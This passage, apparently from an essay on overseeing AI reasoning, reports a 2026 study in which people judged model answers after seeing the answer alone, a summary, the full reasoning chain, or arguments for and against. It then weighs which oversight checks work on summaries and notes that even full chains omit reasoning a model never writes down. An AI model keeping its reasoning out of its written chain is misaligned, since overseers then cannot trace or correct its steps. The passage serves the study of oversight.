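Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared summaries with full chains of reasoning. High-school graduates judged whether a model's answers to hard science and maths problems were correct, as half of them were. Their judgements were right 53.8 per cent of the time when they saw the answer alone, 56.2 per cent with a summary and 60.4 per cent with the full chain. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

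People who read the full chain accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted about as many of the wrong ones, roughly 55 per cent. A fourth group, which saw arguments for and against the answer, also scored 60.4 per cent but accepted only about 47 per cent of the wrong answers. An overseer can ask for such arguments even without the full chain.

Some checks work equally well on a summary of the chain, such as testing factual claims against sources, checking citations and asking the user whether the bridge is steel. But resampling from a particular sentence requires the original text, and the overseer can trace which steps relied on a failed claim only where the summary keeps the links between steps. Even the full chain leaves out any reasoning the model never wrote down.
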